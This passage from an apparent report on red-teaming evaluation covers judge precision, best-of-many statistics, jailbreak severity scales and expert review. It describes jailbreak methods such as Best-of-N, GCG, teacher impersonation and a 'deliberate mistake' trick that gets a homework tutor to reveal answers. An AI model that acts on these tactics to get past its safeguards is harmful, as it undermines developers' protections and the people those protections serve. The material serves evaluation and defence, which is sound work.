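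Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the tutor this gives 5.75% × 80/575, or 0.8%, which correctly counts the successes the judge flagged but leaves out the 20 it missed. Dividing 0.8% by 80%, the share of successes the judge caught, gives the true rate of 1%. But the company can only estimate that share by labelling attempts the judge did not flag, and a person would have to read about 470 of them to find one miss.

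### How a search collects its judge's mistakes

An automated search builds on every attack that scores well, including those where the judge scored a harmless reply as a success. More searching therefore finds more of the judge's mistakes as well as more real successes. The tutor example leaves this out because it treats the judge's mistakes as random.

The largest human check of this effect comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models with 100 requests from HarmBench, and kept only replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The team and hired labellers then rated 6,642 of these. They found 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are clear.)

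Two of the attacks show how a search can exploit a judge's errors without anyone intending it. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and picks the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With that many replies, the judge will wrongly rate some as harmful by chance. GCG-REINFORCE feeds the judge's verdicts back into the search, which can steer it towards replies that the judge misclassifies. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed.

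Schwinn and colleagues then gave four other judges a set of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. On replies to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for one target model and 58% for another. Changing the threshold did not fix this, and neither did combining the judges, because for some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

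These results show that a second judge of this kind adds little when it sorts the first judge's flags, which are what a reviewer receives. They do not show that judges perform at chance on everything a search produces. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the set, so most plain refusals were gone and every harmless reply had been misjudged at least once. The judges were also small models or models built on small ones, and the study included no frontier models as judges or targets.

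Franco (2026) used much stronger judges in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. After automated attacks on three Anthropic models, a panel of five frontier models reviewed every success flagged by the search's own scorer, and Franco counted a success only if four of the five agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flags, depending on the attack and the target. The low figures are consistent with the selection effect but cannot prove it, because no person labelled the replies and the panel may have rejected real successes. The panel members also differed in strictness, with one calling 20% of the replies harmful and the other four calling between 58% and 67% harmful.

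It is safer to have a judge model filter the attacks and people check the ones it flags. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. Human reviewers read all 464 automated attacks that it had flagged as successful, along with 100 that it had not, and found no successful attacks among the 100. GPT-4o missed more successes among the attacks written by people, so it would have been a poor filter for those.

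### Counting the best of many tries

A success rate per goal depends heavily on how many tries each goal gets. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Both figures are legitimate and describe the same target, but comparing them is a mistake because the first is for a single try and the second is for a persistent attacker.

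Chouldechova and colleagues found that mistake in a published comparison. A new method had scored 89% against 31% for GCG, the gradient method, but the new method's score was based on the best of 392 replies per request and GCG's on a single reply. The team also tested repetition without any attack. They sent the 160 supposedly forbidden requests, unaltered, to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness setting turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for one reply per request and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, because the judges differed, and many of the requests were not really harmful.

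The calculation behind these figures also assumes a perfect judge, but the chance of a false flag grows with the number of tries, just as the chance of a success does. Suppose the target never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of replies at random. Over 50 tries at a goal, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, so the judge would report a successful attack on about 92% of goals. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

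The 64% is an upper limit, because it assumes that every goal is equally vulnerable. If attacks always succeed on one goal in 50 and never on the others, the average success rate per try is still 2%, but 50 tries per goal also succeed on only 2% of goals. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, more randomness mostly left the average success per try unchanged but spread the successes over more requests, which raised the best-of-many rate. The result also depends on how strict the judge is. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, 2 requests never succeeded against one small model under one judge, compared with 23 when two judges had to agree.

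### When judges agree with people

Researchers who use automated judges can point to checks that found close agreement with people. *RedDarwin* (2026) reports that its judge matched one annotator on 95 of 100 replies and the other on 96. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with two sets of human labels. The best was JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with 92.3% of the labels in one set and 95.2% in the other. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 100 replies, while a keyword judge agreed on 62%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 89% agreement on 600 attempts.

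These figures are probably accurate for the samples that produced them, but successes were common in those samples. The table shows how the same judges would do, with the same error rates, if one attempt in 100 succeeded. The last column and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Real successes in the sample | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes missed | Precision if 1 in 100 succeeds |
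|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 92.0% | about 38% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 15% |
| Three judges combined in *AI Security Leaderboard* | 89.0% | about 41% | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25% |
| JADES in Mu, second set | 95.2% | 22% | 3.9% | about 8% | 19% |
| HarmBench classifier in Gao | 90.1% | about 45% | about 16% | 2.6% | 6% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for a search that mostly gets plain refusals, because those are easier to judge than the failures in some of these samples. But a judge can agree with people nine times in ten and still produce a list of successful attacks that is mostly wrong. In a milder case from Mu's comparison, the JailbreakBench judge was right about 85.5% of replies in the second set, but only 64.7% of its flags were right. A judge that marked every attack as failed would have been right about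 78% of the replies.

High agreement between judges can hide missed jailbreaks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes small judge models that agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of replies but under-reported successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than 20.

Automated judges agree with human reviewers most reliably when the evidence leaves little to interpret. In *SynChain* (2026), the attacks aimed to make AI agents take harmful actions on a computer, and the judge could read the logs and the files the agents had produced. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 cases and missed no successful attacks.

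The validation sample must also resemble the replies the judge will assess. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 12 models and found the weakest agreement on the models that attackers broke most often. The judge's confidence did not reveal this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which breaks the verdict into stages, calibrated its judges on 859 labelled replies, but that set omits two of the benchmark's attacks.

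How good a judge needs to be depends on the claim it supports. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), an annotator labelled 250 replies, including extra ones near the judge's cutoff, where mistakes are most likely. The annotator and the judge agreed on only 80% of them. But when the paper estimated its results with human labels in place of the judge's, the ranking of its main experimental conditions stayed the same. The judge was therefore good enough for that comparison, although the 94.9% judge in the tutor example is not good enough to count successes.

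### What a human label can and cannot settle

People can usually tell whether a reply is a refusal, and labelling a random sample of the replies an automated judge flags is enough to estimate its precision on them. But people can make the same mistakes as automated judges. Two annotators who checked 80 of the altered replies in Gao's study disagreed on five. In two of those five, the reply opened with a sentence of refusal, which misled one annotator about the harmful text that followed.

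A label also depends on the criterion the labeller used. Schwinn and colleagues had people rate whether the model intended to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. Their 22% is the share of flagged replies that complied at least in part. The share that would help an attacker is probably smaller. Such a label doesn't measure how much harm a working answer would do or whether anyone could realistically use it.

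Labellers can only check claims about subjects they know. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The labellers for *AI Security Leaderboard* were experienced in red-teaming but were not experts in the subjects they labelled. In biology, the automated judges disagreed with them on 33% of the replies the labellers had called successful. Without a biologist, it is hard to tell how many of those disagreements were the judges' mistakes and how many were the labellers'. Reviewers with the right knowledge may also disagree with each other, and recording a single label for each reply would hide this.

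## What makes a discovered vulnerability meaningful

Suppose a mathematics teacher has confirmed that one of the homework tutor's replies contains a finished answer to an assigned exercise. The attack succeeded, but the release team still doesn't know whether it matters. The success may have been a fluke, the answer may be at the back of the textbook, or the attack may depend on a setting that no pupil can access.

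Reviewers can use seven criteria to judge whether a discovered vulnerability is meaningful: reproducibility, severity, help beyond what is already available, generality across requests, realism under a stated threat model, novelty, and usefulness for repair. A finding doesn't have to meet all seven to deserve attention. It helps to judge each criterion separately, since one reviewer may call a finding "severe" because the attack works every time, and another because a single success would be a disaster.

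### The seven tests

Reproducibility is how often an attack works when someone repeats it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders who report safety risks in the company's products, requires a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. Testers also have to state whether they repeated the exact message or only the strategy, because a message may never work again even if the same strategy keeps working in different words.

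Severity, the harm a weakness would cause in use, depends partly on what the system can do by itself. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* contrasts a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems.

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker could do with a model's output and what they could do without it. It changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would provide no uplift today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

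Generality is the range of other requests the attack works on. Posing as a teacher works on many other requests, unlike an attack that relies on a misprint in one worksheet.

An attack is realistic if the attackers a developer worries about could carry it out. A threat model is a written statement of who those attackers are and what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attackers are (from novices to the most advanced hacking groups), and which vulnerabilities are in scope. An attack that requires editing the tutor's hidden instructions is unrealistic for a pupil but realistic for a contractor who installs the software.

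Novelty is whether the strategy is new to the people defending the system. Existing filters and tests are less likely to cover a new strategy, though novelty doesn't make an attack more harmful.

Usefulness for repair is whether the finding tells an engineer what to change.

A program can supply evidence on each test, but an expert still has some judging to do:

| Test | What a program can measure | What an expert has to judge |
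|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Success rate over repeated attempts | Which variations count as the same attack |
| Severity | Number of users, accounts or files within reach | How much harm would follow |
| Help beyond what is available | Results of weaker models and existing tools on the same task | Which baseline is fair, and whether the difference would matter to an attacker |
| Generality | Success rate on requests the search never used | Whether those requests represent the domain |
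| Realism | Queries, time, money and access needed | Who would try it, and whether they have the skill |
| Novelty | Distance from the text of known attacks | Whether the idea is new or only the wording |
| Usefulness for repair | Whether the attack stops working after a change | Whether the explanation identifies the cause |

### A working definition of "universal"

OpenAI has made generality a pass-or-fail challenge. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five biology safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000.

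Requiring one prompt rules out using a different trick for each question, and requiring a clean chat rules out preparing the model in an earlier conversation. The moderation condition means the attack must overcome both the filters and the model's training.

Five questions are a small sample, however. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each question would succeed on all five 33% of the time (0.8^5), but on ten only 11% of the time (0.8^10). OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used ten questions on biology and chemistry, a stricter standard if the questions are equally hard.

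The all-or-nothing rule also means that a team can't win the main prize with a prompt that gets the model to answer four of the five questions, even if those four include the most dangerous one. OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. In 2025 it also promised $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several prompts. A real attacker has no reason to use only one prompt, so that smaller prize arguably covered the more realistic attack.

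Other organisations define universal jailbreaks more broadly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines one as a jailbreak that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term for added text that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A prompt could win OpenAI's prize even if it worked only on biology. A developer that reports finding no universal jailbreak therefore needs to state which requests it tested.

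### When the output is available elsewhere

In June 2026, a dispute over one finding led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline. Anthropic had released the model on June 9 with safeguards against cyber misuse. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

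In its later account, Anthropic argued that the technique gave users nothing new, though it did not deny that the technique worked. In its tests, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

This is the right kind of evidence about uplift, but it covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. A technique demonstrated on easy vulnerabilities might also work on hard ones, and only further tests of generality could rule that out. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the conclusion, says the technique exposed no capability unique to its most powerful models. On June 26, while the model was still unavailable, CNAS described the severity as contested.

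### Severity scales for jailbreaks

The episode led both organisations to each propose a severity scale with four axes. The scales share three: how dangerous the unlocked capability is compared with what is already available, how many requests the technique works on, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic's fourth axis is the effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack. CNAS's fourth is "depth", which ranges from a single exchange through a longer conversation to an agent that works alone for a long time.

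Anthropic's scale, which it calls an early draft, adds up the four scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding stays at level 0, however general or easy the technique is.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it: a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other open findings. This rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay a finding about its own model, although the developer still chooses the scores that go into the sum.

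According to Resilient Cyber, a scale that AI companies own will therefore have a credibility problem. The article also cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a warning. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected machine. A federal directive has since replaced that approach. The article is not neutral, because its writer helped found AIVSS, an alternative scoring project for AI systems. However, Anthropic's four axes do leave out what the jailbroken model can reach in a particular deployment.

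### Three ways to score a finding

The simplest method is to give each finding marks out of ten. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, expert annotators rate each confirmed vulnerability from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), breadth (*B*), novelty (*N*) and reproducibility (*R*). The researchers combine the ratings into a composite score:

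F = 0.4S + 0.2B + 0.2N + 0.2R

They call a vulnerability "high-severity" if *F* is at least 7, and 21 of their 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B qualified. But severity makes up only 40% of the score, so a vulnerability with a severity of 3 and full marks for everything else counts as high-severity with a score of 7.2, while one with a severity of 10 and the minimum for everything else scores only 4.6.

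Novelty also has the same weight as reproducibility, although an attacker gains nothing from a new idea when an old one works. The researchers define both breadth and reproducibility partly by whether an attack survives rewording, so attacks that survive it earn credit twice. Multiplying severity by the success rate would be closer to expected harm, but it would rank disastrous attacks lower if they rarely succeed. A reviewer would learn more from the four separate ratings than from any single total.

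The researchers also planned two checks on the experts' work. Experts would audit a stratified sample, drawn separately from each group of results, to estimate the false-positive rate, and the team would measure how closely annotators agreed. The paper's results tables give a detection accuracy of 89% but neither of these figures. Without them, readers can't easily tell how many of the 47 vulnerabilities another team of experts would accept, or whether that team would rate them similarly.

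*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI scores the harmfulness of a request separately from the uplift the model gives. Graders rate the request before they read the reply, so that a dangerous reply doesn't make the request look malicious and a harmless one doesn't make it look innocent. They then rate uplift by how much of the work the model has left undone. After a mere explanation, the programming and the choice of victim are still ahead of the user, whereas finished code only needs aiming at someone. Graders assess the whole conversation, so they treat three partial answers that together make up a tool as if the model had provided the tool itself.

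Together the scores give a priority of critical, high or medium. If the model writes a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. The scanner is the same in both cases, so the priority partly reflects how badly the model misjudged the request. An attacker can exploit this by leaving out the victim's name. Scale AI's graders disregard cover stories such as a claim to be a penetration tester, but they cannot score an intention that the attacker never reveals. Rating requests separately also lets the graders identify cases in which the model wrongly refused a legitimate one.

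In September 2026, Scale AI ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts against six models. The leading open-weight model gave a violating reply to 44% of them, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two stayed below 1%. Each test was a single exchange, and a language model judged whether the reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues recommend a more demanding test, in which the model writes and runs code as an agent and cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. That would measure severity better. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need it.

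A third method scores the explanation of an attack instead of the attack. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Before writing each attack, the system states why it should work, what condition makes it possible, and what observation would prove the explanation wrong (the falsifier). For the tutor, the explanation might be that it accepts a user's claim to be a teacher without checking it. The condition would be that the tutor has no access to account types, and the falsifier would be a case in which it checked the account before answering.

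An explanation enters the final collection after at least three tests confirm it, including at least one in which the attack succeeded. It must also meet a threshold, where *c* is the number of confirmations and *n* is the number of tests with a clear result:

(c + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 67%, which passes, but a second refutation lowers this to 4/7, or 57%, which fails. The system collected 117 explanations in this way, with 574 confirmations and 85 refutations in total.

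Mao and colleagues then tested the explanations on cases that the search had not used, with one attack per case. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. The rival methods used a different model to write their attacks, but when the team reran its system with that model against one target, the system still matched or beat the four rivals in the comparison. Without falsifiers, the success rate fell by an average of 13 percentage points.

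Another of their experiments shows why generality must be tested separately. In one setting, removing a component that audits the explanations barely changed success on the cases used for discovery, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but reduced success on new cases by 17.8 points.

The explanations also helped with repair. When the team wrote patches for the enabling conditions, attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points, to about 35%. But the method doesn't measure severity, because each benchmark's judge records only whether the harmful outcome occurred, so a human expert would still need to decide which of the 117 weaknesses matter most. The expert would also need to check the reasoning, because AI agents decide whether a test confirms an explanation.

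### Hard cases

Some findings do well on one test and badly on another, and the scoring methods then disagree.

Suppose a model responds to a request for attack code with a program that does not run, but presents it as working. Anthropic would give this a low score for capability gain, because an attacker who has to separate good outputs from bad ones is supplying the expertise the model was supposed to provide. An expert still has to judge how hard the error is to fix. If a competent programmer could fix it in five minutes, the model has helped competent programmers almost as much as if the code had worked, but has done little for novices. The model's failure to refuse also matters if the developer plans to put the same safeguards on a more capable model.

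Wrong output can also cause a different harm from the one the attacker requested. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* counts realistic but apparently invented personal data as "data exfiltration". The researchers reasonably argue that such data can mislead people and assist misuse. But a model that invents a person's address has not leaked one, so an engineer who looked for a leak would waste time.

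A severe result that appears once in 200 tries would fall far short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. But if the true rate is one in 200 and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 200 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. About 600 tries would raise the chance to 95%. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker would recognise the success and whether the failures would attract attention. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, but may have no safe way to check biological instructions. A developer that monitors accounts might block the attacker long before the 200th try.

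A jailbreak can be serious even if it works only once. For example, if a jailbroken model finds a new critical flaw in widely used software, the attacker can keep using the flaw without repeating the jailbreak. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the severity level for such an output even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

Rare results are also difficult to confirm. Even if the one-in-200 rate is correct, a second team that makes another 200 tries has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. One success in 200 is compatible with a true rate from roughly 0.01% to 3%. A failure to reproduce the result therefore does not show that it was false.

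A jailbreak can also make a model less capable, for example by making it answer in an awkward format that uses up much of its attention. Testers can estimate the loss by giving the jailbroken model harmless problems of similar difficulty and comparing its results with the model's normal performance. If the jailbroken model performs no better than a freely available one, the jailbreak gives an attacker no advantage, since the attacker could use the other model without a jailbreak. The open-weight model that answered 44% of Scale AI's prompts is one such alternative. The harmless problems have to resemble the harmful task closely, because a jailbreak may ruin a model's arithmetic without affecting its coding.

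Suppose a trick makes the tutor rude in reply to any request. This could count as high-severity under the composite score, as the example with a severity of 3 shows. On Anthropic's scale it would stay at level 0, because rudeness gives an attacker no new capability. Anthropic's rating seems right for rudeness, but a reviewer should first check whether the trick can cause only rudeness or the search tried only mild requests. If the trick also makes the tutor give finished answers, it is a universal jailbreak.

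The two scoring methods differ more sharply on old strategies that work again. The composite score can deduct up to 1.8 points from an attack for being familiar, while Anthropic's scale gives a public technique full marks for discoverability because anyone can find it. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a release decision. A novelty score is better for judging whether a search has taught the developer anything.

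0DIN, which sells vulnerability detection for AI systems, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and retests them on new models. It reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop suggests that Anthropic's safeguards improved, but 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended access to it, so the comparison is unfair to the older model. Even 11 working jailbreaks would be worth knowing about before a release, because attackers could try them on the first day without any research.

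### Should rare or mild successes be reported?

One reason to leave such results out is that acting on them can make a model less useful. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique posed little danger, its users lost access to the model for more than two weeks and then got a more obstructive version because of a minor finding. A long list of minor findings also takes up reviewers' time and makes a serious one easier to miss.

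Developers therefore limit which vulnerabilities they want reported. Besides applying the 50% threshold, OpenAI's bounty accepts unlisted kinds of harmful agent action only if the harm is plausible, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. Anthropic does not try to stop users extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, because it publishes the prompt itself.

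Rare weaknesses are worth reporting partly because models face so many attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* describes hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests. At that volume, a weakness that appears once in 10,000 tries would still appear repeatedly, and the public will make many more attempts than any test. Minor findings can also combine into a serious attack, which a team will miss if it discards each one separately. Scale AI scores whole conversations because attackers divide a job into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic's scale allows a higher level for jailbreaks that work together.

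A developer that leaves out findings it considers trivial is asking outsiders to trust its judgement about its own product. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the government described the same technique very differently, and outsiders could not judge between the two accounts without the evidence. CNAS proposes a standing government process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models and assess the severity before officials choose a response.

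Much of this disagreement goes away if a team separates recording a success from raising an alarm about it. Severe results belong in the main report, however rare, with the number of tries. Mild results can be grouped by strategy, with a count and one example on a single line for each. Recording them takes little extra work once a reviewer has confirmed them, and it lets the team that tests the next model see whether a strategy that worked once in 200 tries now works 20 times.

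## How experts review strategies and direct the search

Reviewing flagged attempts grouped by strategy takes more steps than checking them one at a time, but it can reveal new areas to search.

### One strategy through review

The homework tutor is allowed to correct pupils' mistakes but not to give finished answers to assigned exercises. Suppose some attacks exploit the conflict between these rules. The attacker deliberately submits a wrong answer and asks for a correction, and the tutor supplies the right answer. This "deliberate mistake" strategy is one of the small groups among the 270 real successes against the tutor.

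The reviewer begins by grouping the 400 flagged attempts, most of which are near-duplicates. A program can do a first pass by converting each message into numbers that roughly represent its meaning and grouping messages with similar numbers. These groups often follow subject matter. An algebra version of the deliberate mistake may end up with other algebra messages and a chemistry version in another group, so the reviewer has to regroup them by what the attacker is doing. The reviewer also needs the failed attempts, because flagged attempts alone do not give a success rate. In the full log, the judge flagged 16 of the 70 attempts that used a deliberate mistake.

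The reviewer then reads a sample of whole conversations, including failed attempts. Two of the 16 flags are the judge's errors. In several of the 14 real successes, the tutor offered hints after the first two wrong answers and gave away the answer only after the third. The final reply alone would not show this. If the tutor can use tools, the reviewer also needs a record of how it used them, since an answer copied from a stored answer key needs a different fix from one the tutor worked out. In the human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Ahmad and colleagues expect red teamers will have to document more as conversations grow longer and models call on other systems.

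After that, the reviewer reruns the attack on the version due for release. Only these new tries should count towards the success rate, because the reviewer was sent the original attempt for having succeeded, which makes it weak evidence of how often the attack works. The reviewer repeats one conversation 40 times, and the attack succeeds in 6 of the 20 tries with the company's output filter on and 13 of the 20 with it off. The filter helps, but without it the model readily gives answers away. The reviewer needs the filtered tries to avoid overstating the danger to schools, and the unfiltered ones to see how much depends on the filter.

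To find what the attack relies on, the reviewer changes one thing at a time and records the number of tries for each variation. Rewording the message makes little difference. Changing the goal matters more. The attack works in algebra and chemistry but not on essays, which have no single right answer. When the reviewer leaves out the wrong answer and just asks for the solution, the tutor refuses every time.

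The reviewer can now propose that the tutor treats its permission to correct mistakes as stronger than its ban on giving answers. Like the falsifiers in Mao and colleagues' system, a good explanation makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If this explanation is right, a pupil who makes an honest mistake should sometimes get the answer too. The reviewer tries ten real mistakes from old schoolwork, and the tutor gives the answer in four cases.

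The reviewer takes that result into account when rating the deliberate mistake as a meaningful vulnerability. Each criterion gets a separate rating, with the reason noted. The mistake is mild and works only in some subjects, but it is very realistic because pupils can trigger it without trying.

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to report the strategy, discard it or send it back to the search. The reviewer could discard it, and note it in the record, if the successes came from a bug that the company had already fixed. If the strategy kept working but every explanation failed, the reviewer would send it back to the search for more variations. Here the reviewer reports it and also gives the search a new task, to find other permitted kinds of help that reveal answers. The new task excludes deliberate mistakes so that the search can't return more of them. Overnight, the search finds that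 a pupil with a multiple-choice question can ask about each option in turn until only one is left.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the tutor example, a machine proposed attacks and an expert filtered them. Experts can also write the first attacks, take turns with the machine, or write the rules and leave the rest to automation.

Experts can supply the first attacks, or seeds, for a machine to vary. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on image generators, using prompts from an open international competition whose contributors were not necessarily specialists. The prompts looked innocent but led to unsafe images. After removing duplicates, the team had 3,748 of the 6,105 prompts left and chose 1,000 as seeds. They used contributors' notes to identify seven strategies, such as coded language and deliberate vagueness. Four language models together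 wrote 20 variants for each pairing of a seed with a strategy, and a clustering program helped select four that differed from one another. The resulting 27,650 prompts led to unsafe images about as often as the originals, according to automated classifiers.

This saves a lot of writing and let the researchers extend strategies to kinds of harm that the human prompts covered poorly. But all the new prompts were built on seven strategies that people had already used. The researchers also report that the number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535. This is weaker evidence of diversity than it looks, because one of the seven strategies is to swap place names and the new collection is nearly 28 times as large. Varying seeds tests known strategies more widely but is unlikely to find new ones.

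When the machine proposes attacks and experts filter them, the experts don't have to attack the model themselves. Ahmad and colleagues expect better automation to let people focus on the most valuable areas and read less unpleasant material. But experts see only what the judge flags. If the judge can't detect an answer that the tutor has spread across five hints, the experts won't see it. They also won't see a promising approach that the search dropped after one failure.

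Experts and the machine can also take turns. Nasr and colleagues describe human attackers as following the same four-step loop as programs, so a person could take over one step of an automated search, for example by keeping an attempt that failed in an interesting way. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) proposes a related workflow for specialists and small companies that test their own systems. They work with the model over repeated rounds, using prompts based on written policies. Alternating saves computing time because an expert can abandon a dead end early. But it is slow because the search has to wait for the expert, and each round builds on whatever the expert found interesting in the last. A second team would also struggle to repeat the exercise because the first expert's choices were part of the method.

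Experts spend the least time when they write the threat model and scoring rules, let machines attack and judge, and audit a sample of the results. Their workload then barely grows with the number of attempts, but an error in the rules affects every attempt. Audits are better at estimating how often a judge is wrong than at finding new strategies, because a sample can easily miss a rare one. A random sample of 200 from the tutor's 10,000 attempts has only about a 25% chance of including any of the 14 successful deliberate mistakes.

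### How instructions steer a search

The people who write red-teaming instructions also decide much of what the search will look for. Feffer and colleagues identified 13 ways in which these instructions vary, including how precisely they name a risk, whether they define harm, and how much time they allow (from 30 minutes to two weeks). Instructions for people usually open with an objective and often limit what testers may do. Those for AI agents usually assign a role and an output format, and many tell the agent to ignore ethical limits. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm may give their attackers very different instructions.

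The researchers' simulations varied the kind of harm and how precisely the instructions named it. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version added a particular poison. A small open-weight model wrote the attacks and revised them with PAIR, and a different model judged the replies. The table shows the average attack success rate across five targets.

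| Kind of harm | Broad instruction | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Narrower instructions lowered the success rate for two kinds of harm, while the rate for psychological harm fell and then rose. For GLM-5.2, the largest target, the rate for physical harm dropped more sharply, from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with the two narrower ones. The researchers suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. A broad instruction may also let the attacker choose easier goals, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better search.

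The success rate also varied with the length of the instructions, from 14.9% for medium ones to 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without.

These effects are modest. The researchers estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. All the factors in the statistical model together explained about 10% of the variation in outcomes. The researchers found the same main patterns with a proprietary frontier model as attacker and as target. But no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how human experts would respond to the same wording. Its statistics also cover how often attacks succeeded, not how many strategies they used.

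Feffer and colleagues conclude that the people who design an exercise largely decide what it covers, because it can't show that a model is free of harms that the instructions left out. This conclusion would hold even if the measured effects were smaller. A search instructed to extract finished answers from the tutor will not reveal whether the tutor humiliates struggling pupils. The researchers therefore want developers to publish their instructions along with their results. If the full text would be dangerous to release, developers could describe it using the 13 dimensions.

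### Outside experts at OpenAI

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff set the first priorities for a campaign based on early test results, expected uses and past policy problems. Ideally, they pair each priority area with questions about who might harm whom, and how. Outside experts then narrow or widen the scope. Their partial independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, although OpenAI still decides who takes part and what they can access.

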